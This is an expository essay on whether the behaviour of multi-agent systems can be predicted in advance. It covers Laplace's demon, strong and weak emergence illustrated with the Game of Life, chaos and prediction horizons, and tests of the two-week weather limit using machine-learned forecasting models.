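# Predictability of behaviour in complex multi-agent systems and the limits of advance prediction

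## What it means for behaviour to be fixed and to be predicted

A multi-agent system consists of several decision-makers, human or artificial, whose actions affect one another, such as drivers on a motorway, traders in a market, or AI programs that send each other messages. Physicists, computer scientists, economists and philosophers have all asked whether anyone can predict what such a system will do, usually with different obstacles in mind. A market forecast may fail because nobody knew how the traders decide, and the remedy is to find out. The sharpest version of the question sets such failures aside. It supposes that the forecaster already knows everything about the agents and how they interact, and asks whether a forecast could still fail.

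People often treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether the future is fixed, meaning that the present situation and the rules of change allow only one course of events. The second is whether a calculation that starts from complete knowledge could arrive at that future. The third is whether anyone could finish the calculation soon enough to use the answer. If tomorrow's weather is fixed but a flawless calculation of it takes a week, the calculation will produce the right answer too late to serve as a forecast.

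### Laplace's intelligence

In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that could analyse all these data. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it could see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

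Laplace wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence, though readers often take the passage as a boast about what science would one day do. In his account, a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and the two look different only because of our ignorance. Probability is the tool for reasoning from partial knowledge. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), argues that this was Laplace's point and that the demon was a straw man. Lawrence splits the demon's power into laws, data and computation, any of which a real forecaster may lack. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, state the same division precisely. The demon knows the true rule by which the system changes and the system's true starting condition, and it can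 calculate any later state arbitrarily fast.

Laplace's demon can predict the future, but its powers do not make the future fixed, since the planets would move the same way without it. Some philosophers, including Karl Popper, have nevertheless defined determinism in terms of prediction. Carl Hoefer separates the two in *Causal Determinism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A deterministic world may be impossible for any finite forecaster living in it to predict, and parts of an undetermined world may be regular enough to predict well. Hoefer concludes that for such forecasters determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all". Neither property implies the other, but his conclusion goes a little far, because someone who knows the rules and current state of a small deterministic system can predict its next state with certainty, and no amount of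 knowledge allows that for a truly random die.

Laplace used a comet to illustrate successful prediction. Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one object and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path. The calculations were immense, but Clairaut finished them in time, and nothing he published could alter the comet's course. He was in effect an external predictor, meaning a predictor outside the system. A trader who publishes a market forecast is an embedded predictor, part of the system being forecast, and faces difficulties that astronomers do not.

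### States and trajectories

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. This includes memory, so if a trader's next bid depends on yesterday's price, the trader's record of that price is part of today's state. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through. A system is deterministic if its present state, its rules and its outside inputs allow only one next state. In symbols, *s*(*t*+1) = *F*(*s*(*t*), *u*(*t*)), where *s* is the state, *u* the outside input and *F* the rules of the whole system.

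Ross Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a heavy iron frame with beads hung in it on springs. Whenever the beads are released from the same positions, they follow the same path. For a system with many parts, Ashby defines the state of the whole as the list of the states of the parts, as a radio bulletin might describe a marathon by giving each runner's position on the road. Physicists call such a list a microstate. A macrostate is a property of the whole that the parts jointly determine, such as the number of runners past the halfway mark. Many microstates share one macrostate, and treating them as the same state is called coarse-graining.

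Laplace's own physics is less clearly deterministic than he thought. Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes John Norton's example of a ball at the top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws permit the ball to stay there for ever, but they also permit it to start sliding at any moment in any direction. Some philosophers reply that the dome is not a proper Newtonian system. Newtonian mechanics also sets no limit on speed, so a body can accelerate out to infinity in a finite time. The laws allow the reverse motion too, in which a body arrives from infinity and nothing in the earlier state indicates that it will.

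Oddities like these depend on idealisations such as smooth space and unlimited speeds. They cannot arise in a system of agents with finitely many states and a fixed table of next states, whose future is fixed by construction. Every such system must eventually return to a state it has been in before, and from there it repeats itself for ever, as *Complexity of Boolean automata networks under block-parallel update modes* (2024) points out for networks of two-valued agents. This prediction is certain but often useless, because the repetition may not come within any time that matters. Three hundred agents with two possible values each have about 2 × 10^90 joint states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ashby called a system "very large" only in relation to a definite observer with definite resources, who cannot observe it completely or carry out the calculations for a full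 prediction. A system can be very large in this sense even if it is deterministic and its rules are simple.

### What complete knowledge would contain

A description of the system starts with each agent's rule, which is what the agent would do in every situation it could meet. A summary of its usual behaviour may leave out something that matters. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied networks of agents built on large language models, in which each agent sees how many of its contacts have shared a post and then chooses whether to share it. An agent's response depended on how many contacts it had, even when the same fraction of them had shared the post. Rules that ignored the number of contacts gave wrong predictions of how posts spread, while rules measured in context predicted the spread, including the tipping points at which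 it changes abruptly.

A group's behaviour can also depend on which agents interact with each other. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) reports experiments on groups of language models whose internal parameters stayed fixed. Pairing agents at random helped them coordinate, but pairing each agent with others of similar preferences could keep the group split, even when every agent took part in every round.

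The list also needs the starting state and any outside inputs that arrive while the system runs, which are easy to underestimate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman stays out in her garden a little longer because she notices a bright star, Sirius. A month earlier, the light she saw had not yet entered the solar system, so a perfect description of the solar system at that time would have missed the cause. The philosopher Jenann Ismael adds that even a description of the whole world needs a further clause, "and nothing else", to rule out interference by something left off the list. If any agent acts on a random draw, as a language model does when it picks its next word by weighted chance, complete knowledge also has to include either the draws or their probabilities.

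### Three agents in a ring

A system of three agents shows why one item on the list cannot substitute for the others. The agents sit in a ring, and each holds a 0 or a 1. At each tick of a clock, all three update together, each taking the opposite of its left neighbour's previous value. We can write the values in a row, with agent 3 as the left neighbour of agent 1.

From 000, each agent reads a 0 and switches to 1, which gives 111. From 111, each reads a 1 and switches back to 0, so the ring alternates between these two states forever. Changing one starting value produces a longer cycle. From 001, agent 1 reads agent 3's 1 and stays at 0, agent 2 reads agent 1's 0 and switches to 1, and agent 3 reads agent 2's 0 and stays at 1, so the next state is 011. The ring then passes through four more states before it returns to 001. If each agent instead took the opposite of its own last value, the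 same start would lead the ring to alternate between 001 and 110.

| Whose value each agent reads | Start | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its left neighbour's | 000 | 111, 000, 111, … |
| Its left neighbour's | 001 | 011, 010, 110, 100, 101, 001, … |
| Its own | 001 | 110, 001, 110, … |

The rule in every row is "take the opposite of what you read". Someone who knew only that rule could not tell which row would come about. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby made the general point that the behaviour of the parts does not determine the behaviour of the whole without the details of how the parts are coupled.

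*Boolean automata isolated cycles and tangential double-cycles dynamics* (Demongeot, Melliti and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematics of such rings. The paper's formula gives exactly two cycles for this ring, one of two states and one of six, which together include all eight possible states. For 31 agents under the same rule, it gives more than 34 million separate cycles, and the starting state alone determines which one the ring follows.

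When the agents update one at a time, the alternation between 000 and 111 disappears, because it requires all three agents to change at once. The six-state cycle remains, because each of its steps changes only one agent. Complete knowledge of the system therefore includes the timing of updates, which a description of the agents and their connections can easily omit. With the timing added, the future of the ring is fixed and anyone can work it out on paper. Defenders of strong emergence hold that some wholes behave in ways that nobody could derive, even in principle, from a description this complete. Weak emergence is the philosopher Mark Bedau's term for macrostates that one can derive only by simulation.

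### What randomness changes

Suppose that at each tick only one of the three agents updates, chosen at random with equal probability. From 000 the next state is 100, 010 or 001, each with probability one third. Even someone who knows everything about the agents, their connections and the starting state cannot predict which of the three will occur. The system now fixes the probability of each next state, whereas before it fixed the next state itself.

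Much of the ring's behaviour is still certain. The first tick puts the ring into the six-state cycle, which it never leaves, and it visits the six states in the same order as before. Only the timing is uncertain. In each of these states, exactly one agent would change if picked, and it has a one-in-three chance of being picked at each tick, so the ring takes three ticks on average to move to the next state. Far ahead, the probability of each of the six states is close to one sixth. This forecast is correct and further study of the agents could not improve it, but it rules out only two of the eight states. Frigg and colleagues note that if the world is fundamentally random, even Laplace's demon would be in this position, knowing the exact probabilities of outcomes but not which ones will occur.

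The numbers that programmers call random are usually not random in this sense. They come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Anyone who knows the generator and the seed can treat the draws as known inputs and the system as deterministic.

### Four things one may predict

A forecaster may want a system's exact trajectory, a probability for each outcome, the system's macrostate, or only the assurance that a particular outcome will never occur. Each kind of forecast has different limits, so an argument that rules out one may not rule out the others.

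Predicting the exact trajectory requires the most knowledge. In the ring, one wrong starting value is enough to put the forecast permanently on the wrong cycle.

A forecaster who does not know a system's starting state can still assign probabilities to its later behaviour. If all eight starting states of the synchronised ring are considered equally likely, following each one forward gives a probability of one quarter that the ring will alternate between 000 and 111. This works because the forecaster has the right rule. Frigg and colleagues show that in some systems a slightly wrong rule yields badly wrong probabilities, and spreading probability over the starting states does not correct them.

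The number of 1s among the three agents is a macrostate. Under synchronised updating, each agent passes on the opposite of the value it reads. As long as exactly one agent reads each value, whether its own or a neighbour's, the new count is always three minus the old one. A forecaster can therefore predict the count at every tick without knowing who reads whom. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, make the same point with the air in an office, which contains some 10^25 molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet the gas law *pV* = *nRT* relates the pressure, volume and temperature of the whole. *Physics of Agents* (2026) applies statistical physics to over 10,000 simulated groups of language-model agents, with each agent's output reduced to one of two opinions, and finds regular group-level patterns.

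Some coarse descriptions have no law of their own. An observer who records only whether agents 1 and 2 hold the same value as the synchronised ring runs from 001 will see same, different, different, same, different, different. Either entry can follow "different", so an observer who kept only the latest entry might conclude that the agents were partly random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar physical case, in which a ball bounces without friction round a table with a curved obstacle on it. The sequence looks highly random if an observer records only which quarter of the table the ball is in every 30 seconds, but recording its position to within two centimetres every tenth of a second reveals the order.

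Predicting that something will never happen can require less knowledge than any other forecast. The three agents in the ring will never settle into a fixed state, because every agent would have to hold the opposite of its left neighbour's value, which is impossible with two values and an odd number of agents. This argument doesn't depend on the starting state or the timing of updates, and it holds even when chance determines which agent updates. The claim covers every trajectory the system could take, so for a system too large to check state by state, no number of successful test runs can replace the argument, though a single counterexample would refute the claim. With four agents following the same rule, the claim is false because the state 0101 never changes.

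## Whether a whole can behave in ways its parts do not settle

The parts of the three-agent ring and their arrangement fully determine what it does. Some philosophers think this is not true of living things or minds, whose behaviour would then be strongly emergent. Weakly emergent behaviour is still determined by the parts and their arrangement, but is laborious to work out. People who call a system's behaviour emergent often don't say which kind they mean, although the two have very different consequences for prediction.

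### Strong emergence

In a 1925 passage quoted in *Emergence's Collapse Problem*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad held that nobody could deduce the properties of common salt from complete knowledge of sodium and chlorine, separately or in their other compounds. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" with complete knowledge of the lower level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* (2002), even the archangel would have to wait for an actual case before it could say what a new arrangement of parts would produce.

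Timothy O'Connor gave a more exact definition in 1994, which *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) criticises. He calls a property of a composite object emergent if it meets four conditions. First, it supervenes on the properties of the parts, meaning roughly that two objects whose parts are exactly alike cannot differ in it. Second, none of the parts has it. Third, it is not structural, meaning that it does not consist merely in the parts having certain properties and standing in certain relations. Fourth, it has a direct "downward" influence on how the parts behave. The number of 1s in the ring meets the first two conditions but fails the others, because it is only the sum of three values and no agent responds to it. A case of downward influence would need agents that took the opposite of what they read in every smaller arrangement but did something else on joining a ring, with nothing in their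 individual rules to account for the change.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain could still not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems coherent.

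Even if Chalmers is right about this, it may make no difference to forecasts of behaviour. An emergent quality such as the experience of red could accompany the physical process without changing what anybody does. Emergent behaviour would require laws that give certain high-level configurations effects that the ordinary low-level laws do not produce. Chalmers finds this idea coherent but knows of no compelling example. He thinks one is most likely to be found in quantum mechanics, under interpretations in which measurement has its own law.

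Bedau grants that strong emergence is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic", since by definition the whole's new power cannot come from combining what the parts can do. He also found hardly any scientific use for it. The recent philosophical papers on the subject all cited the same work by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of it some twenty-five years old. The lack of scientific use is the stronger objection, because physicists have accepted very strange things when experiments supported them. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Emergent Properties* connects the decline of Broad's view with quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry, which joined levels that he had thought separate.

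Only strong emergence would make complete knowledge of the parts insufficient for predicting the behaviour of the whole. How much it would limit a forecaster depends on what that knowledge includes. Broad's archangel had studied the parts only alone and in other combinations, so it could miss how they behave in a new whole. But if an agent's rule covers every situation the agent could meet, it also covers being part of this whole and so includes any downward influence. Chalmers makes a similar point about physics, where one could make the low-level laws complete again by adding complicated ones for the special configurations. Nobody could discover those added laws, however, without observing the whole. Broad accepted that such a law, once found, would be as useful for prediction as any other. Even strong emergence would therefore prevent a forecast only of the first case of its kind.

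Having to observe agents in a group is not in itself a sign of strong emergence. Baumann and Starnini had to measure their language-model agents in context only because each agent's response depended on its number of contacts, and that number is an ordinary input.

### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

Bedau's own proposal applies to a system *S* made of parts whose states change according to a rule *D*, the microdynamic. A macrostate *P* of *S* is weakly emergent exactly when it "can be derived from *D* and *S*'s external conditions but only by simulation". In a closed deterministic system, the only external condition is the starting state. In other systems, the external conditions include whatever enters or leaves and the result of every chance event. Simulating means applying *D* one step at a time, so the work grows in proportion to how far ahead one wants to predict.

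The count of 1s in the synchronised ring alternates between two values, so the count after a million ticks equals the count at the start. Because we can work this out without simulating the ticks in between, the count is not weakly emergent.

The word "only" in the definition means that even a calculator with the powers of Laplace's demon would have to simulate the system, though it would do so much faster than we can. Bedau adds in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that a shortcut rules out weak emergence even if nobody has found it. If someone discovered one tomorrow, we would learn that the macrostate had never been weakly emergent.

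His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. On an infinite square grid, each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. All cells update at the same time. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live, and a live cell stays live if two or three are.

Some patterns are easy to follow. A two-by-two block never changes, since each of its cells has three live neighbours and no cell outside has more than two. A row of three, called a blinker, turns into a column of three and back again. A glider, made of five cells, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Glider guns send out new gliders for ever.

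The R pentomino looks no more complicated than these. It is a vertical bar of three live cells, with a fourth to the left of the middle cell and a fifth to the right of the top one. At the first step the middle cell has four live neighbours and dies. The other four survive, and the two empty corners on the left, which have three live neighbours each, come alive, making six live cells. After 100 steps the pattern has become five blocks, a blinker, a glider and some unstable clusters. Fifty steps later it has only three blocks but two gliders, and it is still growing irregularly.

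In Conway's Game of Life, a glider gun grows for ever because each new glider adds five live cells. Nobody knows how to tell from the five starting cells of the R pentomino whether it will also grow for ever, and people found out by running it. The pattern stabilises after 1,103 steps, and what remains, apart from the gliders moving away, fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

By step 1,103, the pattern contains only unchanging shapes, blinkers, and gliders with nothing in their way. Each of these keeps the same number of live cells, so the total will never rise again. This reasoning is needed to answer the question because nobody can watch the run forever. Anyone who repeats the run gets the same result, so the rule and the five cells were enough to fix the outcome.

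It does not show that there was no other way to find out. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that a shortcut is impossible here, and he relies on experience with such patterns, in which no shortcut has been found. Most claims of weak emergence are conjectures of this sort. Even if they are true, the parts, their connections and the starting state still determine everything that happens, and a forecaster lacks only a short way to derive it.

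Weak emergence is also compatible with a whole affecting its parts. Bedau describes a glider gun that fires every 46 steps, and a cell in the path of its gliders that is live for four steps and dead for the next 42. The gun causes this rhythm in the everyday sense that a traffic jam slows a car. But the gun consists only of cells following the rule, so someone who had never heard of glider guns would get the same rhythm by updating the grid cell by cell.

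### Emergent behaviour that people did predict

Behaviour that is weakly emergent under Bedau's definition can still be predictable, because simulation is a way to predict. People often call a group's behaviour emergent when no member shows it alone, as when a group of language models develops a bias that its members lack, and infer that nobody could have predicted it. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes also take weak emergence to imply predictability in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, although they argue for strong emergence.

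A simulation can predict a process only if it runs faster than the process does. If it takes as long, M. A. Stone, a philosopher whom Bedau mentions, is right that watching a process unfold is not predicting it. Suppose two people play the R pentomino on a board at one step a minute. They will need more than eighteen hours to reach step 1,103, but a computer can compute the result almost at once by going through the same steps more quickly. This speed advantage is not always available, especially for processes that are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method computes the outcome faster than running the process. A simulation also needs the external conditions, which in an open or random system include arrivals and accidents that have not happened yet. Bedau concedes that such systems are predictable only "in principle".

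A forecaster who needs to predict only the general behaviour of a system may not have to simulate the case at hand. Bedau describes two variants of the Game of Life. In one, a cell is live at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are live now, whatever its own state. Every start that he describes quickly collapses into a few small patterns that stand still or repeat. In the other variant, the required number is two, and nearly every start produces a disorderly mass of cells that spreads without end. After watching a few runs of either variant, an observer can confidently predict its general behaviour from a new start. Bedau still counts this behaviour as weakly emergent, because observers learned these regularities from runs rather than deriving them from the rule, and because only a simulation gives the exact cells.

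Another of Bedau's examples is closer to a multi-agent system. In a computer model by Norman Packard, agents search a grid for resources, and their genes determine how they respond to what they sense. In earlier runs with fixed mutation rates, populations did best at rates between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, near a transition between order and disorder. The gene pool tended to freeze at lower rates and became disordered at higher ones. Bedau and his colleague Seymour reasoned that if each agent carried its own mutation rate as a gene, evolution would push the rates down into this range. This happened in their runs, whereas the rates drifted randomly when there was no selection.

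They also reasoned that a population that lost its inherited skills would temporarily need more mutation. When they scrambled every agent's behavioural genes at step 333,333, the average mutation rate rose, then fell back as the population recovered. These predictions about weakly emergent behaviour succeeded. They came from a general idea about evolution, but that idea came from previous runs of the same model, not from its rules alone.

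Predicting a system's large-scale behaviour from the rules for its parts, without a full simulation, can go badly wrong. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) compares several ways of predicting large-scale properties of the Game of Life. Simple equations for the whole grid succeeded once fitted to simulation data, but a model built up from individual cells failed.

A standard approximation, the mean-field model, illustrates how this can happen. It assumes that the eight neighbours of a cell are live or dead independently, each live with probability *p*, the share of live cells on the grid. The chance of exactly three live neighbours is then 56*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵, and the chance of exactly two is 28*p*²(1 − *p*)⁶. A cell will be live at the next step if it has three live neighbours, or if it is live already and has two. The next share of live cells is therefore

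*p*′ = 56*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵ + *p* × 28*p*²(1 − *p*)⁶ = 28*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵(3 − *p*).

For a grid that starts half full, this equation gives a steady share of about 37 per cent live cells. In actual runs from random starts, the share falls to about 3 per cent. The equation uses the right rule but assumes that live cells are distributed independently. In fact they gather into blocks and blinkers, and an average over the grid leaves out that arrangement.

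Schmickl's title refers to strong emergence, but the approximation's failure is not strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, because applying the cell rule step by step produces the data that the approximation gets wrong.

### Emergence relative to an observer

The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that weak emergence is a fact about knowers, not about the world. If a whole is nothing over and above its parts, then needing a simulation to predict it seems to show only that it is hard to work out. Chalmers's version of weak emergence is plainly open to this objection, because he calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles of the lower level. In notes from 1990 he wrote that emergence "is a psychological property". On his definition, gliders would be emergent for someone who has just read the rule, but perhaps not for an experienced player.

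Bedau's version does not depend on surprise, because whether a short derivation exists is a mathematical fact even if nobody has checked, like whether a large number is prime. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, defends him against Wilson but finds his definition too broad, because it counts a patternless scatter of cells as emergent if only a simulation can derive it. Berenstain would also require the macrostate to be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell. People can often follow compressible patterns, such as a glider, without attending to the cells. Wilson and her opponents disagree about whether such patterns are real in their own right, but neither side's case for weak emergence requires the parts to leave the outcome undetermined.

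The boundary between simulating and reasoning is less sharp than Bedau's definition suggests. To find where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps, one can simulate four steps, see that it has moved one cell, and conclude that it will move 1,000. For the R pentomino, as far as anyone knows, one must simulate 1,103 steps before this kind of reasoning works. Paul Hovda, whom Berenstain cites, treats weak emergence as a matter of degree and proposes measuring it by the amount of simulation a derivation requires. This is more useful to a forecaster than a yes or no, because it shows how much work an exact answer takes. Bedau also accepts degrees. His scale runs from macrostates that have a shortcut too long for practical use to those that would take an unfeasible or infinite simulation.

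In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define emergence by comparing observers with different limits on computation. Each observer looks for the program that best predicts some data within a time limit. The best program minimises its own length plus the length of the information still needed to specify the data. Epiplexity is the length of this program, and it measures how much structure the observer has to learn.

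To forecast one step ahead, an observer with little computing time and an observer with much more can both use the update rule, so their programs are about equally long. To forecast many steps ahead, the observer with more time can apply the rule repeatedly. The observer with less time needs a longer program, because it has to learn which patterns occur, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the epiplexity for the smaller and the larger time limit, *X* the starting state, and Φ one step of the update rule. The system is emergent if, as it gets larger, *S*₁(Φ(*X*) | *X*) − *S*₂(Φ(*X*) | *X*) stays bounded while the same difference for *k* steps, *S*₁(Φᵏ(*X*) | *X*) − *S*₂(Φᵏ(*X*) | *X*), grows without limit.

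Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life satisfies this definition, but they support the claim with an experiment on rule 54, a similar one-row system in which a cell switches its value whenever at least one of its two neighbours is on. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the row many steps later. One version had to give the final row directly, and another worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct version did better, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step version suddenly overtook it and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the short rule and now had enough computation to run it.

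They expect such a drop to be unusual. With natural data and an ordinary amount of computation, an observer usually cannot run the underlying process exactly, and more computation helps it find more patterns. A traffic forecaster in this position would do better to learn how jams form and dissolve than to try to simulate every driver.

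## How small errors limit prediction

A forecaster with the right rule and a fast computer still needs a starting state. A measured starting state contains some error, and in many systems the rule enlarges that error at every step.

Suppose a system's state is a single number between 0 and 1. At each step the number doubles and loses any whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 becomes 1.2 and then 0.2. The true starting value is 0.3, but the forecaster measures 0.300001. After ten steps the true value is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.201. After 17 steps they are 0.6 and 0.731, and after 19 they are 0.4 and 0.924. The system is deterministic and the forecaster applied its rule correctly, so the gap comes entirely from the error in the initial measurement.

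Mathematicians call this growth of small errors sensitive dependence on the starting state, or chaos when the system also stays within bounds and never settles into a regular pattern. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found that bounded systems that never repeat themselves ordinarily have this sensitivity. Ruelle (2014), in *Early chaos theory*, objects to the discovery often being dated to Lorenz's paper. He points to Henri Poincaré and says scientists have understood such error growth and what it means for prediction for more than a century.

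Some systems do not amplify small errors. In the synchronised ring of three agents, a single wrong starting value passes from agent to agent, but only one agent has a wrong value at any time.

### The horizon formula

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. It is defined exactly as the limit of (1/*t*) ln(separation at time *t* / starting separation) as the starting separation shrinks towards zero and then *t* grows without limit. Small errors grow exponentially if λ is positive and die out if it is negative.

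Let δ be the starting error and Δ the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. After time *t* the error is about δ × exp(λ*t*). The forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when this reaches Δ, so δ × exp(λ*T*) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

For errors that double each step, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. With δ = 0.000001 and Δ = 0.1, the ratio Δ/δ is 100,000 and the horizon is about 17 steps. A measurement 1,000 times more precise adds only about 10 steps, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Doubling the horizon to 33 steps would take a measurement 100,000 times more precise. Halving λ would also double the horizon, but λ is a property of the system that the forecaster usually cannot change.

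The review *Predictability* calls this formula too naive for any realistic system, for two reasons. The exponent is an average of a growth rate that varies along the trajectory, so some starting states allow much longer forecasts than others. It also describes only infinitesimal errors, whereas real errors are finite and may grow at a different rate once they are large. The formula is still a good guide to why greater precision extends forecasts so little, including in multi-agent systems, where players who learn from one another can also behave chaotically.

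### Lorenz's finite limit for the weather

In 1969 Lorenz argued that weather forecasts may have a limit that better measurement cannot extend, whereas the formula implies that a forecaster can reach any horizon by measuring well enough. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains this argument, which is less familiar and much more pessimistic than the 1963 one.

A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain smaller eddies. Errors in the position and strength of the storm double in about three days. Errors in the clouds double faster, errors in the eddies double faster still, and these small errors spread to larger scales. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, treats the air in each box as uniform, and forecasts storms well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes leaves errors only at a smaller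 scale, where they might grow twice as fast, so the forecast would gain three and a half days. Each further halving would add half as much time as the one before. The total would be 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) days, which never exceeds 14.

One can put the same argument in terms of the horizon formula by letting the growth rate λ(δ) depend on the size of the error. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* adds up the time an error spends at each size on its way from δ to Δ:

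*T* = ∫ d(ln *x*) / λ(*x*), taken from *x* = δ to *x* = Δ.

If λ is constant, this is the earlier formula. For fully developed turbulence, *Predictability in the large* finds that λ(δ) is proportional to 1/δ², so λ is a hundred times larger for an error ten times smaller. Writing λ(δ) = *A*/δ², where *A* is a constant, gives *T* = (Δ² − δ²)/(2*A*). As δ approaches zero, the horizon approaches a maximum of Δ²/(2*A*). A forecaster whose starting error is a tenth of the tolerable error already has 99 per cent of that maximum.

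The finite limit on prediction is compatible with a deterministic atmosphere, because with an error of exactly zero the equations would still give the whole future. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether this limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a distribution of energy across scales that does not match that equation.

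The usual estimate of the limit on weather prediction is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report on an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. That report came three years before Lorenz's argument. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reached "a few weeks" by another route. He expected unobserved small-scale errors to cause wind errors of about one metre per second in the large-scale flow after a day or so, which would then double every three days. After four doublings, or twelve days, they would reach 16 metres per second.

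Errors at the smallest scales may not be the main problem in most actual forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined sets of simulated forecasts in which the largest starting errors were at the longest wavelengths, and concluded that large-scale errors may often limit forecasts of regional weather. In those cases, better observations of the large scales would still help.

The horizon also varies from day to day. Forecasters estimate it by running a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states. The weather is in a predictable phase if the runs stay close together, but if they separate quickly, forecasters report probabilities. Palmer describes relief agencies that send supplies ahead of a storm once its probability passes a threshold they set beforehand.

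### Tests with machine-learned weather models

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on some forty years of reconstructed past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based models at many forecasting tasks. Such a network uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state some hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input. Researchers have used these networks to test the two-week limit because they run quickly and make it possible to calculate how each input affects the result.

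Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Every forecast improved, and the average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent. In a subset of 61 forecasts, they adjusted the starting state to reduce error over 32 days. The large-scale pressure pattern in these forecasts stayed usefully accurate for 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable until day 33. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

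The tuning needs the weather that one wants to predict, so it can't be used to forecast. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that good starting states exist, and they suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. When they started a different network, Pangu-Weather, from the tuned states, its error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Some of the tuning had therefore corrected for faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements, which limits what the result shows about the atmosphere.

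A larger difficulty is that these networks lack the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz's argument depends on. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the starting errors a thousand times smaller. The small errors grew very fast in physics-based models, as Lorenz expected, but not in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four newer models that generate many possible forecasts, over one five-day period in June 2021. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, but the models reproduced the fast early growth at small scales poorly.

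Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to coarse-grained training data, which leave out fast and small motions. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In a network trained only on the slow variables, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. That network also forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately than one trained on all the variables. They then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and the forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small errors grew fast and the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

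Their explanation is that a coarse network learns the average effect of the small motions without tracking them, and so avoids the errors that come with tracking. This helps in forecasting large weather patterns, but it also means that slow error growth inside such a network is poor evidence about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim's forecasts followed the real weather, not another run of GraphCast, but the record they tuned to already contained all the effects of the small motions on the large ones over the month. The tuning could compensate for those effects in advance, which a forecaster without that record cannot do. The two-week estimate therefore still holds as a limit on real forecasts of daily weather, though the exact figure for the largest patterns is less certain than textbooks suggest.

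### Why the climate is a different forecast

In the doubling example, the forecaster loses track of the number after 17 steps but can still predict that it will be below 0.5 half the time in the long run, which is true for almost every starting value. The starting error does not affect this forecast, because the forecast is about all the states the system passes through, regardless of their order.

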